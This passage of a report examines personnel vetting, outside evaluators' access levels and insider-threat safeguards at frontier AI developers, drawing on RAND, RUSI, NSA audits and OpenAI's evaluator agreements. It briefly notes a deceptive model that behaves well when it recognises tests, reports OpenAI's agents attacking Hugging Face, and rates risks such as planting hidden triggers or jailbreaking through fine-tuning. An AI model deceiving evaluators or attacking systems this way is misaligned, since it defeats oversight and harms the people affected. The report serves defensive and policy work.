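Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting RAND's levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, recommends security broadly in line with a RAND level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Taken literally, SL4 would include background checks for everybody and screening every six months for some, but the company can be broadly in line with a level without committing to any single measure.

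Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 says that only a small number of experts would have access to a model that crossed its highest risk threshold, but does not explain how Meta would vet them. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, a claim that does not cover foreign intelligence services.

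In its 2025 job notices, the UK's AI Security Institute required successful candidates to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard before appointment. It strongly preferred people eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check, and said that some posts would need a higher clearance. Together, the Baseline Standard and the Counter Terrorist Check included a search of the Security Service's records but no credit search.

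In the United States, CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so its federal employees undergo government vetting. The staff of private companies that develop or run tests with the centre do not necessarily undergo the same vetting.

### What would show that vetting works

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that developers could disclose evidence about insiders' means (what an internal model would help them do), motive and opportunity. Vetting counts as evidence about motive. A company would summarise its checks for high-risk posts, report breaches of security rules even where nobody meant harm, explain how it handles worrying behaviour, and say how many people it flagged, as far as privacy and employment law allow.

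As evidence about opportunity, the company would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including how many can use models with reduced safeguards. These counts would help readers interpret the vetting figures. For example, 30 completed investigations would be reassuring if 30 people could copy the weights, but alarming if 300 could.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends sending the details to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use a published account of the checks to avoid them. Publishing the details could also compromise privacy. If only 20 people can copy the weights and the company announces that it flagged one of them, colleagues may guess who it was.

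It also treats a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, while warning that foreign agents are difficult to catch. But the number may also be low because the company flags only extreme cases, searches poor records, or has managers who are reluctant to report a friend. A company that improved its checks might flag more people the following year without being any less safe.

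Even a careful search that finds nobody is strong evidence only if the search was likely to find an agent. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the company employs one agent, and *s* the chance that the search would find that agent. If it finds nobody, and there was never more than one agent, the remaining chance is:

*P*(agent, given that the search found nobody) = *p* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

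Suppose that *p* is 50% and the search finds nothing. The chance that an agent is present falls to about 17% if the search would find one 80% of the time, but only to about 47% if it would find a well-trained agent just 10% of the time. Both companies could truthfully report that they had checked everyone and found no spies. Nobody has a good estimate of *s* for a trained agent, so the report alone would not show which company was safer.

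A company could learn something about *s* by testing its own checks. An outside team could submit invented applicants with known problems, such as a borrowed identity, a false employer or an undeclared directorship, without telling the people who run the checks. The company could then report how many problems those people found. This would measure how well the checks detect false paperwork, but would reveal little about whether they would catch a spy who uses her real name and has a genuine career.

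Regulators could also ask how many people received sensitive access before their checks were finished, how many checks are overdue, and how often managers granted exceptions. The number of refusals overturned on appeal would give some idea of how often the checks wrongly exclude harmless people, if applicants can see enough of the evidence to appeal. An auditor can check all these figures against the company's access records, which is easier than verifying anyone's loyalty.

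## Checking outside evaluators without losing their independence

Outside evaluators may have to report that a developer's model is dangerous, yet the developer usually decides whether they can test it. As with staff, the depth of vetting can depend on how much harm their access would allow. But vetting meant to keep out spies could also keep out critics, which is a much smaller problem when a company vets its own engineers.

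### Three levels of access

Companies, evaluators and governments have no agreed terms for what an outsider may see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose some in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They took their three levels of access from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

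| Level | What the evaluator can see or do | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts, read the answers and consult basic documentation | Basic assurance and finding some weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey box" | See some internal data, such as how probable each possible next piece of text was; fine-tune the model; read more about its training, safeguards and test results | Drawing out a model's capabilities more fully |
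| AL3, "white box" | Inspect the weights, design, training data and the numbers the model computes as it works; read full development records | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

An evaluator can be at different levels for different material. For example, METR's access to the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol counts as AL2.

Evaluators ask for deeper access because a model's answers can mislead them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could behave well until its release, and that outsiders may need to examine its internals to find out. In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development.

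The levels measure how deeply an evaluator can see into a model, but not which version she receives. A biologist who only sends prompts to a model that doesn't refuse requests is at AL1, although she can get answers that no customer could. A developer that based its vetting on the levels alone would treat her much like a member of the public.

### How the Access–Risk Matrix works

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, individually and in three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The experts included engineers, evaluators, red teamers and security specialists, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily reflect Google's views. The report covers access for private evaluators and independent researchers to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It does not cover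 access for government regulators.

The result is a table called the Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is a kind of access, such as reading training data, and each column is something that could go wrong. These are the full ratings for two rows.

| Risk | Querying the model | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft: getting a working copy | Medium. Somebody could train an imitation on its answers | Medium. Somebody could take the weights with the safety training removed |
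| Capability reconstruction: learning enough to build something similar | Low. Probing reveals what the model can do | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation: altering the model itself | Not applicable | High. Somebody could plant a hidden trigger or remove safety controls |
| Jailbreak: getting past the safeguards | High. Patterns in the refusals suggest ways round them | High. Fine-tuning can undo the safety training |
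| Weaponisation: using the model to do harm | Medium. Working attacks could spread | High. Somebody could use a hidden trigger to cause harmful behaviour |
| Accidental exposure | Low. A tester might reveal weaknesses by mistake | Medium. Experiments could have unforeseen effects |
| Credential compromise: a thief using a tester's login | Medium. Testers may store or share logins carelessly | Medium. A thief could gain wider permissions |
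| Access persistence: access that outlasts the work | Medium. Somebody could go on collecting information | High. Somebody could go on altering the model |

A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier but is not the main route. A low rating means the access contributes little or only indirectly.

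These ratings are expert judgements informed by research papers and published incidents, not by counts of how often evaluators with write access have tampered with a model. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, accept that some of the threats are hypothetical, and want developers and evaluators to collect real data to improve the ratings.

A high rating also doesn't measure the size of the damage. Both rows have a high rating for jailbreaks, but a jailbreak by prompt lasts for one session, whereas a change to the weights affects everyone who later uses that copy. The second row also covers both AL2 and AL3, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a private test copy gets the same ratings as one who can edit the version that customers use.

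Most evaluators have more than one kind of access, so a developer should read all the rows that apply together. A red teamer who only sends prompts is rated low for accidental exposure, but her notes count as evaluation data, which is rated high. The matrix has no column for an evaluator who falsifies her findings to help a flawed model get released, so a developer that relied on it to decide whom to vet would overlook that danger.

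### Controls on people

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with controls, several of which concern people more than software. They recommend security screening of evaluators' staff to protect against theft, and vetting of third parties to protect against weaponisation. They make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for both. The developer could also set different levels of access based on a person's clearance or the scope of the test.

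The report does not define the screening or specify who should make the decision. Joint responsibility could mean that the evaluator's employer investigates its own staff and the developer only inspects the procedure, or that the developer reads every file. The first arrangement gives the developer much less opportunity to exclude an evaluator it dislikes, and leaves fewer copies of the evaluator's bank statements that could be stolen.

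The evaluating organisation needs checking as well as its staff. Hurel and colleagues want a mandatory review of an evaluator's security before the evaluator receives access, mainly to protect its logins. ITPro has reported that "misconfigurations" traced to Irregular, an AI testing firm, led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Background checks on Irregular's engineers would not have found a badly configured test.

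The developer sets logins to expire when the work ends. Both sides then follow an exit checklist, look for dormant accounts and confirm that the evaluator has destroyed the data she was meant to destroy. These steps protect equally well against a spy, a thief with the evaluator's password and an honest person's failure to log out, and they require no private information about anyone.

Hurel and colleagues suggest "IP non-compete clauses" to stop evaluators from helping a rival copy a model, but these clauses could harm evaluators' independence. If a company drafted one broadly, it could prevent an evaluator from working for other developers, and an evaluator with only one client would find it hard to risk offending that client.

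### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved outside researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA, which they could copy. Within days, somebody had posted the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak.

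Meta offered LLaMA for research in general, so the release was not a typical safety evaluation. It is not publicly known who posted the model, so the leak does not prove that Meta approved the wrong person. A thief could have taken the files from an honest researcher's computer.

The leak does show the danger of relying on approval when many people hold a copy. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A background check that halved each person's chance of leaking would reduce this to about 39%. Giving the model to only ten people, with no background check, would reduce it to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer should first ask whether an evaluator needs a copy at all. An evaluator who works on the developer's servers and cannot export the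 weights has no copy to leak, deliberately or by accident.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's post at length. The table combines those passages with limits that thezvi and Mother Jones report.

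| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and test results; records of changes made during training; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
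| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only at first; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, including unreleased ones; the tests and their results; safety documents | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
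| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | The models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Goodfire's work resembles AL3 for the internals it studies, while METR has a narrow view of one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR can still choose its own priorities and experiments within that run.

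OpenAI has the power to approve each team member in many cases, but little else is public about how it checks the assessors. The passages that thezvi and ITPro quote mention access, resources and "safety arrangements", but not background checks, the grounds for rejecting somebody or a way to appeal.

OpenAI's earlier terms for outside testers do not fill the gap. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to keep its secrets, treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, get written approval before publishing, and take all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised use of the information. The excerpts do not mention screening the people who will handle that information.

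An assessor's own rules can provide some of the missing protection. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organisation shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of it. The document does not mention background checks, but Apollo was working towards certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard whose list of controls includes screening staff in proportion to the risk.

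METR checks people's backgrounds when it hires them. It is unclear whether Anthropic ran its own checks on the six METR employees now working inside the company, or whether it could reject someone METR had chosen.

### Crowd testers

Developers also use large numbers of people to attack their models, in public contests or as paid piecework. Little is public about how developers vet these people. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies on laptops that the organisers supplied. The organisers could not have vetted that many people in any depth, and had little need to, because participants could only send prompts.

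OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* takes a similar approach to software flaws. It authorises anyone who follows its rules to test certain systems, and OpenAI promises not to sue over accidental violations made in good faith. Testers must report flaws promptly, stop if they reach data such as model weights, and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI allows their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Because these conditions concern testers' conduct, OpenAI doesn't have to judge their character.

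This would be a poor way to distribute a model without refusals. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber for security researchers who need a more permissive model. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system based on identity and trust, and add that it doesn't cover evaluations outside cybersecurity.

The company that manages the workers can also be the weak point. Hurel and colleagues recount a Business Insider report that one of Anthropic's contractors had left a folder open to the public. The folder held guidance on which websites people could use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. The report found no evidence that anyone had misused the folder, but vetting the workers would not have prevented the exposure.

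### How a check could keep out a critic

Nadia is an invented evaluator at an independent testing firm. Last year she published a report saying that a developer had exaggerated the strength of its safeguards. Her firm now proposes her and five colleagues for a new evaluation of that developer's models. The developer accepts the five but says that Nadia does not meet its security requirements. The worry about independence can be set out as an argument:

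1. Nadia can test an unreleased model in depth only if the developer lets her in.
2. The developer decides whether she is trustworthy enough.
3. The decision depends on judgement and on evidence that outsiders cannot see.
4. The developer benefits from a favourable report.
5. The developer can therefore reject a likely critic and call it security, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

Outside evaluators do depend on the developer, at least before a model's release. Anyone can test a public product, but American and British developers give outsiders access to unreleased models largely by choice. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed what counts as sufficient, so the company still has a lot of discretion.

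However, Nadia's employer or a government could decide instead. Most remedies for the problem start by moving at least part of the decision away from the developer.

Because vetting relies on judgement and hidden evidence, it is easy to use as a pretext for rejecting an evaluator. Debts, relatives abroad and old mistakes are common among harmless people, so a developer that wanted to reject Nadia could probably find something in her past that sounded relevant. It might not even realise it was doing this. A manager annoyed by her report could honestly find her cousin in a foreign ministry more worrying than a colleague's.

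There is little evidence that developers behave like this. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has the power to approve individuals, but does not allege that the company used it to exclude a critic. OpenAI also made its agreement with METR after two METR employees had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But exclusions could go unreported, because evaluators who never got access have no findings to publish, and those who hope to return may not want to complain.

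A developer's power to reject evaluators can influence them even if the developer never uses it. If Nadia's firm expects trouble over her, it may leave her off the list, and her colleagues may soften their next report to avoid the same treatment. Money can add to the pressure. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a good sign about Goodfire, but OpenAI would still have had an unusual amount to offer its assessor.

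The choice of evaluators also affects how much a clean report means. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A blunt evaluator would find and report the flaw 60% of the time, a timid one only 20%, and neither would report a flaw that did not exist. The chance of a flaw falls to about 29% if the blunt evaluator reports nothing, but only to about 44% if the timid one does. A reader who doesn't know that the developer excluded the blunt evaluator will trust a clean report too much.

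### What a developer can reply

A developer can reply that it cannot let strangers decide who sees its secrets. If Nadia leaked the weights, the developer would suffer a loss that her firm could never pay for. The developer also has to protect its customers' data and obey export rules, which may prevent it from showing some material to foreign evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) observes that the tension between access and security makes many developers hesitant to give evaluators deep access. OpenAI had a recent reason for caution, since it signed the four agreements only weeks after Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested for allegedly hiding a recorder in its offices.

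OpenAI also told NPR that the field is new, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The assessors can already ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

This reply justifies checking Nadia, and refusing her if she has stolen files from a previous client. But it doesn't explain why the developer should be the only judge, or why the developer should not have to give a reason.

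It also doesn't justify every other restriction on assessors. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could admit Nadia and then give her a narrow subject, too little time or nobody useful to talk to. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

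OpenAI employees may also be more careful about what they tell an assessor, because the company recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in that investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The firings may have this effect whether or not they were justified.

Control over publication matters too, and Apollo's agreement handles it better than OpenAI's published contract terms from 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can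 say so. A similar rule for vetting would let Nadia's firm disclose that the developer had rejected one of its six evaluators.

### Limiting the developer's veto

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish in advance the grounds on which it refuses people, and the facts it will never count, such as earlier criticism of the company. Nadia's firm could then ask which ground applied to her. A foreign service could read the list too, but the developer can publish its grounds without revealing how it checks them. Vague wording is a harder problem. "Unresolved security concerns" would cover almost anyone, while "took confidential files from a previous client" would be hard to apply to Nadia.

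Giving reasons for a refusal and allowing an appeal would help with the vague cases. Someone outside the developer's management would decide whether the evidence supported the refusal. The appeal would have to be quick, because Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks and Nadia would gain little from winning after hers had finished. A reviewer with a week to decide could handle a disputed contract or a mistaken identity, though probably not secret intelligence.

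Evaluation reports could disclose refusals even without an appeal. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, proposes that reports include standard information about who the auditors were, what resources and access they had, and the integrity of the process. Adding the number of people the developer refused would take almost no extra work. One refusal would prove little, but a developer that repeatedly refused people who had written critical reports would need to explain why.

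A neutral vetting body would take the decision away from the developer. Nadia would send her documents to the body, which would tell the developer only whether she was suitable for a given kind of access. The body could not easily be neutral if developers paid for each decision and could take their business elsewhere, so it would be better for them all to pay a fixed contribution. A government agency doing the vetting could also search intelligence records, but it might have its own reasons to exclude a foreigner or a critic of its policies. Either kind of body would hold files on evaluators from many firms, which would make it an attractive target for hostile intelligence services.

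Several developers could instead agree to accept the same clearance. If Nadia already had one, a developer that rejected her would have to explain why it distrusted someone its competitors had admitted. She would also go through one investigation instead of four. However, an error in that investigation could count against her at every developer, and a spy who passed it would be cleared at all of them. Each developer would still have to check for conflicts of interest, because Nadia might own shares in one company and not in another. The companies would also need to define AL2 and AL3 the same way. Otherwise, a clearance granted for one company's test might allow much more access at another's.

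Testing on the developer's premises reduces how much anyone has to trust Nadia, because she can study a model without receiving a copy and the developer can record what she does with it. That could justify a lighter check than sending her the weights would. But the developer then controls her computer, her building pass and perhaps which employees she meets, and it could watch her tests closely enough to prepare for them. A dishonest evaluator could also listen to conversations in the building or leave a recorder behind. Remote access to a secure server avoids both problems, though she cannot then question engineers in person.

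The best arrangement for Nadia depends on what she has to see. If she needs only a model's answers and some internal data, her own firm can screen her under published criteria, with a reviewer available if the developer objects. Screening by a neutral body is probably worthwhile only for evaluators who must read or change the weights, and there should be few of them. The developer could keep an emergency power to suspend their access, provided it tells the reviewer why within a day or two and the firm can mention the suspension in its report.

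## Safeguards after a person has been admitted

Petra is a hypothetical red teamer who works for a foreign intelligence service. She passed the checks run by the AI developer that employs her because her background contained nothing false or alarming. Nobody at the company suspects her, so a safeguard can stop her only if it applies to everyone who does the same job.

### What each safeguard would deny her

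| Safeguard | What Petra loses | What she can still use | Cost to honest staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the task needs | Files and models outside her own evaluation | Everything inside it | Waiting for permission |
| Separation of projects | Other teams' plans and findings | Whatever colleagues tell her at lunch | Duplicated work, and fewer people who see the whole |
| Approval by two people | The power to export weights or change a safeguard alone | A partner who approves without looking | Delays, especially at night |
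| Logs of access and of model inputs and outputs | The ability to copy files without leaving a trace | Her memory | Less privacy |
| Inspection of rooms | A recorder that stays hidden for months | Her own ears | Small, mostly staff time |
| Limits on devices | A phone or USB drive to copy with | Memory and handwritten notes | Harder to work from home or hear from family |
| Prompt removal of access | Her login after she leaves or changes team | Whatever she has already learned | An abrupt cut-off can feel like an accusation |

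Limiting access is probably the most useful of these, because it works even if nobody ever notices Petra. If her test takes three weeks, her permission to use the model without refusals can expire after three weeks. The developer has to apply her access limits to its internal AI tools too, because an assistant that can search every document may summarize a file for Petra that she could not open herself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says security staff at frontier companies have already identified this risk.

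Requiring two people to approve a request protects well against a lone spy. In the invented company with 5 agents among 5,000 staff, an agent's randomly chosen partner would be another agent less than 0.1% of the time. It is much more likely that a tired partner would approve whatever Petra sends him. The partner therefore needs to understand the request and have time to refuse it.

A log of the files an evaluator opens can miss the most sensitive material, which may be in the model's answers. But signs of spying are hard to spot in a log of prompts, because Petra's job is to ask for dangerous things. A reviewer could compare her prompts with the agreed test plan and ask about the ones that don't fit. The prompt log also collects every successful attack in one place, so the developer has to guard it as closely as the model.

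Automatic alerts, like background checks, can produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. If software examines 5,000 people every working day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will produce about 1,250 false alarms a year. A security team that investigates each one thoroughly will question many harmless people, but a team that doesn't may miss a spy.

Inspecting rooms limits how long a device can work. A routine check found the recorder at OpenAI, but a weekly inspection still allows up to a week of recordings, and more if the device transmits them.

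### Why knowledge is harder to contain than weights

Guarded servers can protect model weights, but not algorithmic insights such as training methods. An insider would have to move a very large file to steal a frontier model's weights, but could steal a training trick by remembering two sentences.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal. But an insight can be valuable without being complex. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is among the most important ideas in the field, and it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

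Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if they have the computers, data and engineers to apply it. A method may lose its value within weeks if someone else discovers or publishes it, so a developer could reasonably apply its strictest rules to a few recent methods and relax them as the methods become widely known.

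RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISLs), which build on one another as its levels for weights do. The table shows the levels that matter most against an insider.

| Level | Measures against an insider | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Few; mostly ordinary computer security | Very little |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it; security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers | Little |
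| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of members; no personal devices or removable drives for AI research; software that looks for unusual behaviour; spot checks | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two people for access to the most sensitive insights; encryption between compartments; compulsory holidays; rules on travel, social media and reporting relationships | Likely to change how the company operates |
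| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two top compartments; no remote work on protected insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping the work going |

Holidays are compulsory because irregularities may surface when the person who usually hides them is away. Another ISL4 measure is the "canary trap", in which the company plants false information and waits to see where it turns up.

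At ISL4, a planted employee like Petra should be able to reach only one compartment. This would greatly reduce what her service gets, even if nobody recognises her as a plant. But good AI research often comes from combining ideas from several areas, which compartments prevent.

RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is worth paying for. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that defending against states required advanced physical protection, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it justified the cost. Both groups largely accepted that the strictest measures would be expensive. The framework rests on the judgement of 20 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present it as a starting point and don't test whether compartments have stopped anyone.

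### What the NSA changed after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with wide access to the NSA's systems, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, he had taken about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

The agency responded with 40 measures called the Secure-the-Net initiatives. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, watched for unusual behaviour, and ran independent audits.

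In August 2016 the Inspector General reported on seven of the 40 measures, chosen because they concerned people with special permissions. The NSA had carried out two effectively. It had written a new system for limiting administrators' powers, and it had counted its administrators and removed powers from those who did not need them. It had partly carried out two more, which concerned two-person access to data centres and an extra login step for administrators. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

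The other three measures had not worked as intended. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not reduced the number of those users or of "data transfer agents", who are allowed to move files with removable media. It could not reliably have measured a reduction, because it didn't know how many of either it had before the leaks. Officials no longer had the spreadsheet that listed privileged users, and the list of transfer agents had become corrupted. After the NSA made people reapply for these powers, the number of people in each group rose.

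The NSA replied that it had greatly reduced its risk through several layers of defence, and that no plan could remove the risk entirely. The auditors agreed that some risk would always remain, but attributed the failures mainly to the lack of a strategy, since officials had put speed ahead of working out which risks to reduce.

Some of the problems lasted for years. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that two-person access still wasn't working properly in the NSA's data centres and equipment rooms. According to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019), the agency's inspector general repeated the finding in a report covering the six months to March 2019.

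These audits measure whether the NSA did what it had promised, not whether doing it prevented thefts. The public cases give, at best, a rough idea of how well safeguards prevent thefts. Harold Martin, another contractor, took more than 50 terabytes of data over about 20 years, and the FBI did not arrest him until August 2016. Reality Winner, also a contractor, printed a secret report in May 2017 and mailed it to a news website. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and that she was the only one of them who had emailed the website from a work computer. The logs made it possible to identify her within days, but only after she had mailed the report.

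There is good evidence that the NSA's records could help to catch a thief, but very little on how many thefts its reforms prevented. An attempt that failed because a server was locked may leave no record. The more basic lesson for an AI developer is to find out who has special permissions before promising to reduce their number, and to have somebody check that doors and servers are actually locked.

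### Wide access at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, described how much ordinary employees could see at OpenAI, citing five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, or monorepo, and that anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

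The monorepo's size and complexity may once have protected it, because a thief would have needed a long time to search it. An AI agent can now do that. Wide access also helps outsiders. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach internal systems, including the monorepo.

Some staff warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details of GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, though those channels could still have held important information.

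OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo excludes the model weights and some of its code. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. On 2 November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", with researchers from Cathedral, a start-up that had recently claimed to have hacked Anthropic.

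Both accounts could be true, because Petra might be unable to reach the weights but still able to read a lot of code she had no reason to see. However, Reuters describes past as well as present practice, and outsiders can't tell how much is still open. According to one of the Indian Express's sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

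OpenAI had already been restricting some projects for longer. *OpenAI is ramping up security*, a Decoder article that draws on the Financial Times, describes "information tenting", under which staff could discuss the model o1 only with colleagues cleared for the project. An employee quoted by Design & Reuse complained that "you either had everything or nothing". If that is accurate, the secrecy made work harder for honest staff, while a spy cleared for the project could still see all of it. Narrower permissions would lead to more access requests but give each person less to steal.

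Some offices now have physical barriers as well. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and closed-off areas, and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter. Such barriers slow people down. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

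### Training and former intelligence officers

OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen staff are working for someone else. Its trainers tell a story about spies who sent a blonde woman, then a redhead, then a young man to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. Mint gives much less detail about the training at Anthropic and Google.

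This training may help an employee notice that a new friend asks too many questions. It would not hinder Petra, and it might tell her what her colleagues have learned to look for. None of the companies appears to have published evidence that the training works. A company could test it by hiring an outsider to approach staff and counting how many report him, much as companies send fake phishing emails. The results would be informative, but employees might resent the deception.

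AI companies are also recruiting people who used to work in intelligence. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in June 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Board members and advisers do not normally investigate employees, but Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its staff.

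According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, most salaries for such work range from $200,000 to about $500,000. Former officers know how intelligence services recruit and may recognise an approach that a computer security specialist would miss, but they have less power over senior executives. Asked about executives' private lives, Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for these posts, said, "Security teams don't have a veto." This is a reason to report risks involving the chief executive to the board rather than to the chief executive.

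There may be a drawback for foreign staff. Jun, the invented engineer whose parents live in China, might hesitate to tell a former CIA officer that the police have visited them, unsure whether his employer would help his parents or start a file on him.

### Reporting an approach or a debt

Anthropic warned investors that states and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. A company will rarely learn of such pressure unless the employee mentions it, so the most useful precaution is to make reporting it safer for the employee than keeping quiet.

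It would help if the company promised in writing that nobody will lose their job, pay or immigration sponsorship for promptly reporting an approach, a threat or a debt. The company may still need to move Jun away from the files that officials want, but it can give him work of equal standing and tell his manager only that he has changed projects. The promise can't cover somebody who has already sold secrets, but an early confession should still count in their favour. Otherwise, someone who has made one small mistake has good reason to obey the next demand.

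Jun also needs practical help. He could speak first to a named person outside his management chain, who would explain what must go to security and what can remain private. The company could pay for an independent lawyer and, except in an emergency, get Jun's agreement before contacting the FBI. The company can't protect his parents in China, and shouldn't suggest that it can. For an employee with debts, a low-interest loan or a financial adviser might cost less than a month of extra monitoring. She shouldn't have to hand over years of bank statements to get that help.

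Colleagues may notice trouble before any software does, and other people had noticed it in many of the thefts that PERSEREC studied. But a request to report anything suspicious invites people to report accents and family visits. A better form would have colleagues describe what the person did, such as requesting files outside his project or asking to borrow a login. They should also be able to say on the form whether he might need help, since the behaviour may come from illness or a divorce.

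People will stop reporting concerns if their reports are ignored. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed quickly to release the models on time, and according to the employees, the company added no protections. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. It isn't clear that acting on the emails would have prevented the attack, but colleagues who heard about the reply had less reason to report a concern themselves.

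### Espionage and whistleblowing

Owen is an invented evaluator at Petra's company who believes that executives hid a failed safety test. Late one evening, he copies the results to send to California's attorney general. Petra copies the same file for her handler. The access log shows two people opening the file at night and contains nothing that would distinguish the spy from the whistleblower.

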